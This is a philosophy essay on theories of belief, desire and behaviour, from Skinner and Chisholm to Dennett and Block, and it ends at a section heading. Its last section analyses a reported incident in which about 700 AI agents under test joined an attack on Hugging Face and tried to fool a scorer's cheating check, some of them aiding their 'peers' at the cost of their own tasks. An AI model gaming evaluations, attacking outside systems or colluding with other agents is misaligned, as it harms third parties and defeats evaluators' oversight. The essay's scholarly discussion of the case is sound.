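Chisholm thought we could describe everything merely physical without intentional sentences. For example, instead of saying that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12, we can say that pressing certain keys makes it print "12". He thought nobody could describe a person's beliefs this way without inventing terms that have no use outside psychology.

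To support this, he examined attempts to define belief by behaviour. Rudolf Carnap had suggested, roughly, that a speaker's word applies to whatever he is willing to apply it to. But suppose Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes when someone asks "Hund?" By Carnap's definition, his word for dogs applies to the fox. Going by what Karl says most of the time doesn't help, because this may be the only fox he ever meets, and then "Fuchs" would not apply to foxes. We could instead say that "Hund" applies to whatever Karl believes an animal to be when he uses the word, but then we can't use his words to define his beliefs.

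Other philosophers and psychologists started from signs. They said a bell is a sign of food to a dog if it affects the dog as food would. Chisholm asked how similar the effects had to be. If one shared effect is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, since all stimuli excite nerves. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it is a sign of food only if the dog tries to eat it.

Actions that involve no words or signs raise the same problem as the example of the man with the dental appointment. His arriving on time is evidence of a belief only if he has the right desire. We can't define the desire first, because his going to the dentist shows that he wants clean teeth only if he believes the dentist will clean them.

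This circle is a serious obstacle to translating mental words into descriptions of behaviour, but researchers can still study beliefs and desires. Adams and Dickinson changed how much rats valued a food without changing what the rats had learned about the lever, so they could test the two parts of the explanation separately.

### The painting and the word "Dutch"

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech by the same processes that make a rat press a bar, rather than by translating mental words. He held that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response.

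Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, pointed out that the person might instead have said "Tilted", "Hideous" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" In each case, Skinner could only say that some other property of the painting was the stimulus. Since a painting has as many properties as we have ways of describing it, one will always fit the remark, but nobody can say which until the person speaks. Chomsky concluded that stimuli in this sense were no longer part of the physical world and had been "driven back into the organism". We can identify the stimulus only if we know what the speaker noticed or was thinking about.

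Proper names are a further problem for Skinner's account. Skinner said that a name is a response under the control of a particular person or thing. Chomsky replied that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", though he had never been in the presence of either. He thought "control" was a misleading substitute for "refer to", one of the terms that Chisholm could not define without mentioning beliefs.

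Chomsky criticised Skinner's use of laboratory terms outside the laboratory, as he later did in his reply to *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*. In 1938, Skinner had defined a stimulus as a part of the environment that is lawfully related to behaviour. By that definition, few stimuli are known to affect ordinary speech. If a stimulus is instead anything that reaches the senses, there are many stimuli, but no known laws connect them with what people say.

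Skinner never wrote a reply to Chomsky's review. In a lecture that accompanies the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, he admitted that he had probably been "shirking a responsibility", and welcomed an answer from another behaviourist. In *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, MacCorquodale (1970) argued that Skinner had offered a hypothesis that the laws found in the laboratory also govern speech. In his view, a hypothesis does not have to come with its proof, and Skinner's had the advantage of relying on processes that experimenters had already demonstrated. MacCorquodale also thought that much of the review attacked other behaviourists' doctrines that Skinner did not hold.

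The second complaint is fair, and the first is a reasonable defence of publishing the book. Skinner can also say that the painting is only one of several influences on the speaker. If a friend has just asked which school the painter belonged to, the speaker is much more likely to say "Dutch" and much less likely to say "Tilted". But "Where did the artist come from?" would have nearly the same effect. The two questions sound quite different but are alike in what they ask about. A Skinnerian would have to trace their similar effects to a history of reinforcement, even for a question the speaker has never heard before.

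### Quine's opposite conclusion

The American philosopher W. V. Quine accepted Chisholm's point that intentional terms can be defined only by using other intentional terms. Foxall (2008) reports in *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited* that Quine drew the opposite lesson from Chisholm's. Quine wanted a language for science in which two names for the same thing are always interchangeable. Reports of belief do not allow this, so he concluded that science should do without them, though he did not expect people to give them up in daily life.

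Foxall thinks this rule suits physics but not psychology. He argues that behaviourists need intentional language to explain why a person's behaviour is coherent across times and places. When they avoid such language, they often resort to assuming that a suitable learning history exists, even though nobody can find it.

The facts about language don't settle this dispute, because terms that can only be defined together might describe something real that physics leaves out, or they might describe nothing. Foxall's argument is better evidence because it concerns what psychologists can explain with these terms. But we might be unable to do without the terms even if the content of beliefs caused nothing.

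### Pitch, meaning and Twin Earth

The American philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the difficulty with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she is singing has a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and loudness. It would still have broken if the word had meant something else, or nothing. Neurons, too, respond to the electrical and chemical signals that reach them. What a brain state is about might therefore be as irrelevant to the movement the state causes as the word's meaning is to the breaking of the glass.

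Kim's exclusion argument also threatened to make mental properties irrelevant, but List, Menzies and Woodward could answer that an intention can't change unless something in the brain changes. A thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975 suggests that the content of a thought can differ without any difference in the brain. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and jugs is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Suppose the thirsty woman lives in 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, and has a double on Twin Earth whose brain exactly matches hers, apart from the water in it. When they say "water", she refers to H₂O and her double refers to XYZ.

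Putnam's argument was about the meanings of words, but other philosophers extended it to beliefs. If someone carried the woman to Twin Earth in her sleep, her belief that there was water in the jug would be false, although her double's belief, expressed in the same words, would be true. The two beliefs differ in content, but both women cross the room in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a coin in a vending machine. A coin is genuine only if it came from a mint, but the machine responds to its size and weight, so it would accept a perfect counterfeit.

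One response is that the two women share a *narrow content*, which depends only on what is in the head, and that this content causes their behaviour. Perhaps both think of the jug as holding the clear, drinkable liquid found in lakes. Critics doubt that what is left after we subtract everything that depends on the surroundings is still about anything. They compare it to a "narrow value" that a coin and its counterfeit supposedly share.

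Another response is that the women do behave differently, since one is trying to get water and the other XYZ. That is true, but it doesn't show that the content of their thoughts causes their bodily movements. A burn from the sun and an identical burn from a lamp also differ, because only one is sunburn, but that difference doesn't make either hurt more.

### Content as a product of learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske accepted that a brain state sets off a movement only through its physical properties. He looked for a causal role for content in an earlier process, learning. Suppose that a pigeon gets food for pecking a key, but only while a red light is on. Let *F* be the light's being red, *M* the pecking, and *C* a state of the pigeon's brain.

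1. *C* *indicates* *F*. Under the conditions in which the pigeon learns, *C* occurs only when the light is red, so P(*F* | *C*) = 1.
2. Pecking brings food when the light is red and not otherwise.
3. The food strengthens the connection between *C* and pecking, so that *C* comes to cause *M*. Dretske described this as *recruiting* *C*.
4. Learning recruits *C* because *C* indicates *F*. If the light is red half the time, every peck that accompanies *C* earns food. Pecks that accompany a brain state unrelated to the light earn food only half the time.
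5. *C* thereby acquires the function of indicating *F*, and this gives it its content.
6. So the content of *C* helps to explain why *C* causes *M*.

The fifth step allows for false beliefs. If *C* occurs only when the light is red, it cannot misrepresent the light, just as smoke cannot misrepresent fire. But something that has a function can fail to perform it. If an experimenter later switches on an orange light that also produces *C*, *C* misrepresents the light as red.

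*Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of cause. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement is the *triggering cause* of the cursor's movement. The hardware and the program are *structuring causes*, because they are why moving the mouse moves the cursor. In the pigeon, *C* triggers the peck by its electrical and chemical properties, just as the soprano's note breaks the glass by its pitch. The fact that *C* indicated a red light is a structuring cause, because it explains why *C* leads to pecking rather than preening. Dretske also held that behaviour is the whole process of *C* causing *M*, not the movement *M* alone, so on his view whatever explains why *C* causes *M* explains the behaviour.

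Reinforcement recruits *C*, and Skinner thought reinforcement made content unnecessary. He could accept every step up to the fourth and say that "*C* means that the light is red" is only a name for the pigeon's history. Dretske could reply that this explains what meaning is but gives no reason to deny that *C* has any. Dennett had accused Skinner of confusing explaining something with explaining it away. On both views, the pigeon pecks because of its history with red lights. Dretske adds an inner state that carries the effect of that history into the present, and an account of how the state can be wrong.

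Recruitment describes habits better than it describes actions done for a goal. The connection from *C* to pecking, like the strength *H* in the simple model of lever-pressing, does not change when the animal comes to dislike the food. The thirsty woman's belief is even harder to explain, because she may never before have believed that there was water in that particular jug, and learning can't have recruited a state that has never occurred. Dretske recognised that beliefs combine with one another and with desires to produce behaviour that nobody has reinforced. The parts of her belief, such as her idea of water, may have been useful to her in the past, but their history explains much less directly why the whole belief now makes her cross the room.

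### Functions from natural selection

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan also bases content on history, but her theory relies mainly on natural selection and does not require reliable indication. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argues that a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why there are now more things of that kind. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals with hearts to survive, so pumping is the function. A thing can have a function it rarely performs. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, but very few ever do.

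Millikan works out what a signal means by looking at the animals or mechanisms that use it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when a predator was near, so the slap means danger. It means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, though it would then not indicate danger in Dretske's sense.

Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, objected that selection cannot distinguish finely enough between contents. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and in its pond these are nearly all flies. Its brain state might represent a fly, a small dark thing, or food. Millikan can rule out "small dark thing", because such things kept the frog's ancestors alive by being food. It is less clear how she could choose between "fly" and "food" if all the food they caught was flies. This may matter less for frogs, which perhaps represent nothing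 so precise, than for people, who can know that Eisenhower is in command without knowing that the next president but one is. A theory of human belief has to explain such differences, and a history of survival or reinforcement seems too coarse to explain them.

### Swampman

In 1987, Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp as he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise his friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it has never interacted with the friends or objects they are supposed to be about. Dretske's and Millikan's theories imply the same, since Swampman has not learned anything or inherited anything from ancestors.

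Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman would have no beliefs, since he could hold a normal conversation. Millikan's defenders answer that she is describing what beliefs are in actual animals, and that an imaginary creature made by lightning is poor evidence about that. Similarly, a chemist can say that water is H₂O even though people can imagine water made of something else. This is a good answer, though a limited one. Swampman would also start to acquire a history as soon as things began to go well or badly for him.

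But Swampman raises a different problem for the view that content is a cause. If he is thirsty (or in whatever state he has instead), he will walk to a jug exactly as Davidson would. We have removed the content and left everything inside the body the same. Woodward's answer about intentions does not work here, because a brain's history can differ while the brain itself stays the same. The intervention is coherent, though impossible in practice, and it does not change the walk.

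### Explaining the wiring or the walk

Dretske would answer that the walk does change if we change the history *before* it shapes the brain. A pigeon that had never earned food under a red light would not now peck when it saw one. He is right, and the history is still a cause even though it is remote. However, critics complain that he has explained why a kind of brain state is connected to a kind of movement, when they wanted to know why a particular movement happens. The structuring was over before the woman stood up, but we ordinarily think that what she believes makes a difference now. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) tries to meet the complaint by extending Dretske's non-reductive view of behaviour to intentional states.

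The content also comes too late to be the reason *C* was recruited, because *C* acquires its content by being recruited. *C* was recruited because it had correlated with red light. The content arose later from that past correlation, and Skinner could cite the same correlation between light, pecking and food.

Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, argues that Dretske should not have conceded that a state's power to affect behaviour depends only on what is inside the head. Lalor's example is a man who wants to buy briquets for his grill but can't recognise one. The man looks up a dealer in the telephone directory and comes home with what the dealer sells him. If people in his town used the word "briquets" for a different substance, a man with the same brain would want that substance and come home with it.

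The difference between the two purchases comes from the directory and the dealer, so the example does not show that content moves the man's limbs. But most of what people want to explain about one another is not how their limbs move. If the dealer has closed, the man will drive to another town or ask a neighbour, which involve quite different movements. Someone who knows he wants briquets can expect him to do one or the other, and to stop once he has them.

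## Theories on which beliefs and desires are not inner causes

A neighbour can make such predictions about the man who wants briquets without knowing anything about his brain. Some philosophers have concluded that beliefs and desires are not states in the head that move a person's limbs. Their accounts are *deflationary*, meaning that beliefs and desires amount to less on these accounts than on the ordinary view. They are easy to confuse with Skinner's, though most of them are less critical of everyday talk than he was.

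Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, separates two questions that people confuse when they ask whether beliefs are real. The first is whether sentences such as "she believes that there is water in the jug" are true, and the second is whether there are any such things as beliefs. It can be true that a man did something for his children's sake even though there are no such things as sakes, and "belief" might be a misleading noun in the same way. A third question is whether sentences about beliefs explain what people do, since they could be true without explaining anything.

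Skinner held that sentences ascribing beliefs and desires claim to name inner causes, that people invented these causes, and that such sentences do not explain behaviour. He did sometimes translate one into a description of behaviour and its history, however. Foxall takes radical behaviourism to be defined by this attempt to explain behaviour without ascribing beliefs and desires, not by a ban on inner processes.

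### Everyday psychology as a false theory

*Eliminativism* is the view that there are no beliefs or desires. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argued that everyday psychology, which he called *folk psychology*, is a theory, and that it is probably so wrong that a completed neuroscience will replace it.

To show that it is a theory, he compared its generalisations with those of physics. A physicist can cover every moving body with one law by using letters for numbers:

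If a body has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, it accelerates at *f*/*m*.

Folk psychology has generalisations of the same form, with letters for propositions:

If someone wants *p*, believes that if *q* then *p*, and can bring about *q*, then she brings about *q* unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another plan.

If *p* is "I have a drink" and *q* is "I go to the jug", this law explains why the thirsty woman walks to the jug. Churchland thought that "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from such laws, just as "mass" and "force" get theirs from the laws of physics. If the laws about belief and desire are badly wrong, the two words may refer to nothing.

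Churchland thought folk psychology had a poor record. It explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, or how people catch a ball on the run. It treats learning as acquiring and storing beliefs, but an infant first has to learn how to do that. It has also stagnated. The ancient Greeks used essentially the same theory, and Churchland thought we were hardly better than Sophocles at explaining people with it. People now apply it to fewer things than they did when they attributed anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly fit together, but beliefs and desires don't fit with them. Churchland concluded only that we should take the elimination of folk psychology seriously.

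Churchland's charge of stagnation is weaker than it looks, because a theory of why people do things need not explain sleep, and psychologists have learned things about action that the Greeks could not have told us. Adams and Dickinson published their devaluation experiment in the same year as Churchland's paper, and later experimenters found conditions in which a rat acts from habit rather than from what it expects and wants. Churchland could reply, correctly, that these results don't require a rat's inner states to have contents that a sentence could express. The experiments are therefore better evidence for inner states that track outcomes and their value than for beliefs exactly as folk psychology describes them.

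Some philosophers defended beliefs by calling them functional states. Many kinds of brain can realise such states, so, they argued, neuroscience cannot displace them. Churchland parodied this defence using alchemists, who attributed the shine and melting of metals to a spirit called mercury. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" was a functional state, which many substances could realise, and that alchemy described a level of its own. Since this defence would have saved a theory that deserved to be abandoned, multiple realisation cannot by itself show that beliefs exist. That also requires showing that the supposed state makes a difference, which List and Menzies's test is meant to do.

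In *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, van der Burg and Eardley (2000) accept that Churchland's argument is valid but deny that folk psychology is an empirical theory. Bennett, for example, thinks it is true by definition that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants. No experiment could refute that. But a definition does not guarantee that anything fits it, so Churchland could still ask whether anything in us does.

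### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

A popular objection is that nobody can coherently assert eliminativism:

1. The sentence "there are no beliefs" means something only if it expresses a speaker's belief and an intention to communicate it.
2. If eliminativism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions.
3. So if eliminativism is true, the sentence is meaningless.
4. A meaningless sentence is not true.
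5. So eliminativism is not true.

Churchland replied that the first premise is a theory of meaning that assumes folk psychology, so an eliminativist will reject both. He borrowed a comparison from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differed from dead ones by having a substance called vital spirit. Someone could have argued that anyone who denied vital spirit refuted himself, because if he were right, he would have none, so he would be dead and his words would be meaningless.

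This answers the charge of self-contradiction. But biologists have explained life without vital spirit, while eliminativists have not yet explained assertion or persuasion without belief. Churchland could only imagine how they might. In one of his stories, future scientists describe the brain by complex states in a space of four or five dimensions, and a spoken sentence is a one-dimensional projection of such a state, as a shadow is a flat projection of a solid body. The story shows that we can conceive of replacing beliefs, but it is not evidence that we will have to.

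Churchland and Skinner both thought that everyday explanations of behaviour cite things that do not exist, but they disagreed about what should replace them. Skinner looked for the causes of behaviour in the environment. Churchland expected them to be inside the head, as most people assume, but not in a form that most people would recognise as beliefs and desires.

### Minds as make-believe

*Mental fictionalism* is the view that talk of beliefs and desires is a useful pretence. Adam Toon defends it in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), and edited a collection on the subject, *Mental Fictionalism* (2022), with Tamás Demeter and T. Parent. Toon starts from things that do carry messages, such as notes, maps and pictures. He thinks that when we say the woman believes there is water in the jug, we talk as if she had something like a written note to that effect in her head, though there need be no such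 note. The talk is useful because it conveys something about her and what she is likely to do.

Kendall Walton, a philosopher of art, gave an example of how a pretence can convey a fact. Someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener now knows where to look on the map, though nobody thinks that Italy is a boot.

Skinner's explanatory fictions are different because he thought people sincerely believed in the inner causes they cited, and that this belief did harm by keeping them from looking for the real ones. For Toon, ordinary speakers are like a reader who enjoys the Sherlock Holmes stories, while for Skinner they are like a tourist who writes to Holmes for help and should be told the truth.

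The pretence about Italy works because the coastline really has that shape. Similarly, if it is useful to pretend that the woman wants a drink but not that she wants a fight, something about her must account for the difference. A fictionalist who says that this is a pattern in her behaviour must explain why sentences about beliefs are not simply true descriptions of that pattern.

Pretending also looks like a mental state. A child who pretends that a broomstick is a horse imagines something she does not believe. If there are no mental states, it seems that nobody can pretend to have any. A fictionalist could reply that talk of pretending is itself part of the pretence, but that doesn't explain what is really going on. A better reply is that pretending is a way of behaving. The child gallops and neighs, but she does not try to feed the broomstick. Yet a child who believed it was a real horse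 might not feed it either, if she also believed it had eaten. To tell pretence from belief by behaviour, we seem to need her other beliefs, which is the circle that Chisholm found in attempts to define belief. This objection doesn't refute fictionalism, but a fictionalist has to break the circle or explain pretence in some other way.

### Believing as being disposed

*Dispositionalism* is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle described a skater who believes the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. The skater readily says so and objects when others deny it, but also skates warily, shudders, pictures accidents and warns other skaters. For Ryle, having the belief consists in having these tendencies, which are not signs of something hidden behind them.

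The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has developed the view since 2001. On his account, each belief has a stereotype, made up of the dispositions that people associate with it. Someone has the belief if she fits the stereotype closely enough, and departures from it can be excused, for example if she has a reason to hide her opinion. The dispositions include drawing conclusions and having feelings. Someone who believes that the ice will break, for instance, is disposed to feel surprised if it holds. Because Schwitzgebel doesn't try to define belief in purely behavioural terms, he can accept Chisholm's point that mental words can't be defined without using other mental words.

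Schwitzgebel's view is most distinctive in mixed cases. He imagines Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark in class than when a white student does. Schwitzgebel says that she partly fits the stereotype of someone with that belief, and that once we have described how, there is nothing more to find out. If a belief were an inner item, there would presumably be a further fact about whether she had it.

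Ryle held that having a disposition is not being in any particular state. Schwitzgebel can allow that brain states underlie Juliet's dispositions, but he does not identify her belief with any of them. Both think sentences about beliefs are often true.

Skinner would say that a disposition only redescribes behaviour, as "musical ability" redescribes good playing. But when we learn that a skater is keeping to the edge because he believes the ice is thin, we also learn about behaviour we have not seen. He would warn a child, and he would skate out to the middle if a reliable person told him the ice was a foot thick. Like Rachlin's account of what rats want, though, this explanation leaves out what it is about him now that gives him these tendencies.

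### Predicting a rational agent

*Interpretivism* is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable as a rational agent. Dennett introduced the idea of a system that people can predict in this way in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and he explained how to make such predictions most fully in *True Believers* (1981). To take the intentional stance towards something, you assume it is rational. You work out what it ought to believe, given its position and purposes, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will do what best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

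Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other strategies. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left on the stove takes the *physical stance*, relying on what things are made of. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven takes the *design stance*, assuming that it will work as its maker intended. The intentional stance is most useful when the other two are impractical. Someone playing a chess computer, for example, might predict that it won't take a knight because it knows that it would eventually lose a rook by doing so. Dennett says that a typical position allows many legal moves but only about half a dozen worth considering, so the player can rule out most moves even when they can't predict which one the computer will make.

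Dennett's intentional stance also works on a thermostat, since we can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett considers treating a lectern as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so the beliefs and desires add nothing to our predictions.

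Dennett allows that a thermostat has beliefs, but only very limited ones. It has no concept of heat, since an engineer could use the same device to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give it eyes that can see people shivering, ears to hear complaints, enough geography to expect cold in a Canadian December, and the job of buying its own fuel. It would then need a far more complicated interior and would be much harder to use for anything but heating a room. Dennett thinks that its states would gradually come to be about heat and about that room. Although he doesn't look for separate beliefs inside a system, he thinks that only a system with the right sort of interior could be so widely predictable.

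Bennett thinks that Dennett should not have counted thermostats as having beliefs. Bennett's *unity condition*, which thermostats fail, allows us to ascribe beliefs and desires only when they unify behaviour that no simpler description unifies. If all a sea creature does is wave its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers its behaviour, and talk of beliefs adds nothing. Another animal might seek food in many ways, in response to many different signs. All these episodes have in common is that the animal can do something to get food and does it. The condition is a sensible improvement, though it makes having beliefs a matter of degree.

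### Patterns that observers can miss

If having beliefs is a matter of being predictable, whether someone has them may seem to depend on who is predicting. The American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so clever that they can predict everything people do from physics alone. To them we would be like thermostats. The thirsty woman would then seem to have a goal from her neighbours' point of view but not from the Martians'.

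Dennett answered that although people choose whether to take the intentional stance, its success does not depend on their choice. Suppose Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and says, "You're coming home early? And bringing the boss to dinner?" Then she asks the caller to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the path of every vehicle the car might hit on the way. Without the intentional stance, he could not understand how the human did it, so Dennett concluded that he would be missing something real.

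Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what it means for a pattern to be there. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, that shows five black bars on a white background. A computer changes some of the dots at random. Sending the picture one dot at a time takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so the list takes 90 bits, and the description of the bars need not add many more. If the computer has changed half the dots, listing the exceptions takes more bits than sending the whole picture, and nobody can see any bars.

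On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody has thought of that description. Creatures with other senses or interests could miss a pattern that we see at once, and we could miss theirs. This is a good answer to the charge that goals exist only for an observer, because an observer's interests affect which patterns he looks for but not which ones are there to find.

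The definition doesn't distinguish patterns of *belief* from other patterns. The lectern's staying put is also a real pattern, with a very short description, so Dennett still needs something like Bennett's condition to exclude it. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism about beliefs, and proposes a stricter test, on which a system fully fits a pattern only if a short program could translate its physical states into that pattern. This would count against interpretations that fit only with a long list of special rules.

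Dennett's view also allows beliefs to be causes in one sense. He points out that a stockbroker could have ordered 500 shares with many different movements of his fingers and voice, and the market would have reacted in the same way. The reaction depended on his decision to buy. List and Menzies test for this kind of dependence, which doesn't require the decision to be a separate item in his head. Dennett's view is harder to reconcile with the idea that motives produce actions. Suppose that mercy and self-interest would each predict everything Davidson's poisoner does, and everything he would do in other circumstances. Dennett thinks that when two interpretations do equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right. Someone who thinks that motives produce actions will say that one of the two motives made the man act, even if nobody could tell which.

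### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine designed to refute the idea that intelligence is only a matter of behaviour. Programmers list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party always replies sensibly. They might base the replies on what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

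The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever anyone types, but Block thinks that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the only intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. He compares it with a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only passing each one's moves to the other.

Nobody could build the machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and an hour's conversation has 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that if the claim he is attacking is about what intelligence *is*, one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

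Churchland does not have to say that the machine has a mind, because he thinks that even people have no beliefs. He can also agree that the machine differs from people in the way that matters, because he expects the true theory of cognition to describe inner processes. A fictionalist does not have to say that it has a mind either, if that means literally having beliefs. But pretending that the machine has beliefs would help us predict its replies as well as the same pretence helps us predict Aunt Bertha's, so the fictionalist needs some other reason to treat the two differently.

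The problem is worse for Ryle, who held, as Block notes, that when we judge a performance intelligent, we are asking about capacities and habits, not causes. The typing machine can't shudder or skate warily, but Block extends the example to a robot. If the robot's senses can register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for every sequence of inputs. Ryle would then have to grant that the robot has a mind. Schwitzgebel could deny that it does, because his stereotypes include dispositions to feel and to reason, but he would need evidence other than the robot's behaviour that it lacks them.

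Dennett's original definition also covers the machine, since people could reliably predict its replies by treating it as rational. When Block presented the example in 1978, Dennett answered that intelligence requires giving sensible replies without an explosive growth in searching. Block replies that Dennett thereby concedes the point, because he makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He adds that a version of his machine might pass if the system only has to postpone the explosive growth, and that people might fail if they have to avoid it altogether.

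Block is right that Dennett conceded something, but a theorist can require a system to have a complex interior without supposing that any part of it is the belief that there is water in the jug. The machine is a good argument against accounts that consider only what a system does and would do, but not for the claim that beliefs are inner causes.

Skinner could reject the machine for a different reason. Its conversation is not operant behaviour, because the consequences of its replies never made it more likely to give similar ones again. He would trace the replies to the programmers' histories. That verdict seems right here, but it depends on the machine's origin. Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by accident.

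### Walking and being carried

If there are agents, the woman's walking across the room must differ from two porters' carrying her across it on a stretcher. A dispositionalist can say that she would stop walking if someone told her the jug was empty, whereas the stretcher would keep moving. Dennett can say that we predict her walk from her own beliefs and desires, and the stretcher's path from the porters'. Skinner can point to the consequences of her earlier walks. Eliminativists can expect neuroscience to distinguish the two crossings without attributing a reason to her. Someone who thinks that a movement is an action only if a belief and a desire cause it will think that even Dennett requires too little of agents.

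| Account | Are sentences about beliefs true? | Do they name inner states? | Do they explain behaviour? | Do agents survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner's view | Not as people usually mean them | They claim to, but people invent the inner causes | No; the person's history does | As organisms whose behaviour depends on its past consequences |
| Eliminativism | No | They claim to, but nothing fits the names | No; neuroscience will | Not as beings that act on beliefs and desires |
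| Fictionalism | Only within the pretence | No | They help people understand and predict, but cite no real causes | Only within the pretence, though the behaviour is real |
| Dispositionalism | Often | No; they describe dispositions | Yes, by fitting an act into a pattern | Yes |
| Interpretivism | Yes, when they belong to the best interpretation | No, though the pattern requires a suitable interior | Yes, by picking out patterns that make a difference | Yes, by degrees |

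## What each theory implies about goals in artificial systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI systems could exploit weaknesses in software when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the systems' work. The industry uses the word "agent" for such a system, a language model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, whether or not it is an agent in the philosophical sense.

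Faults in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks. They soon found a shortcut to the answers, but on METR's account they believed that the scorer would also check their method and fail them for cheating, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face for fooling this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed. A false belief seems to explain what they did, as it does when a thirsty woman crosses the room to an empty jug that she thinks holds water. But "believed" and "hoped" are the kind of words that Skinner removed from his students' reports about the pigeon.

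### What would make the motive real

Skinner would explain the agents' behaviour by their training. If it had rewarded passing tests, whatever tended to produce a pass became more likely, and in his view a motive adds nothing to that history. His account suits these systems better than it suits Block's typing machine, because the consequences of their earlier outputs shaped them. But METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so someone still has to supply the history, as with Dennett's robber. A history of reward for passing tests also seems to predict that agents with the right answers would submit them. To explain why they didn't, we need to know what they thought the scorer was checking.

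On the causal theory of action, METR's sentence is true if the agents had states that represented learning about the scorer as something to bring about and the attack as a way to do it, and if these states caused the attack in the right way. Davidson's challenge applies because METR contrasts this motive with stealing the answers, and either would have been a reason to break in. METR's evidence includes the agents' written reasoning, which came before the actions and may have helped cause them, but might also have been a by-product, as Wegner thought conscious intentions were. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it says are often unreliable.

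Dretske would ask how the agents' internal states acquired their functions. Suppose that during training some state occurred only when a task had a strict marking scheme, and that acting on it brought reward. Training would then have given the state its function because of what it indicated, and the state could later misrepresent a lenient scorer as strict. This might explain the agents' general idea of a strict scorer. But their belief about this particular scorer came from a paper describing the test, so it raises the same difficulty as the woman's new belief about the jug.

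A dispositionalist would ask how closely each agent fits the stereotype of someone who wants to know how the scorer works. Some fit it less well than METR's sentence suggests. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their "peers", and that some ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks to get information for the others. These agents behaved more like helpful colleagues than like people curious about the scorer. It may therefore be easier to attribute the motive to the joint project than to every participant. Schwitzgebel would add that if the agents felt nothing, none of them fit the whole stereotype.

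For an interpretivist, METR was taking the intentional stance, and its sentence is true if it belongs to the best interpretation of what the agents did. They worked on several projects that had little in common except that each might have led to a passing mark. The supposed aim therefore unifies behaviour that no simpler description unifies, as Bennett required. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses the same test but draws a more realist conclusion. He thinks that success in explaining a system as an agent is evidence that it is one but isn't what makes it one, just as success in explaining motion by gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

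A fictionalist could repeat METR's sentence as a useful pretence. It suggests, for example, that the agents would have lost interest in files unrelated to scoring. As with the thirsty woman, though, something about the agents must make this story more useful than one in which they wanted money.

### Being trained by reward and wanting reward

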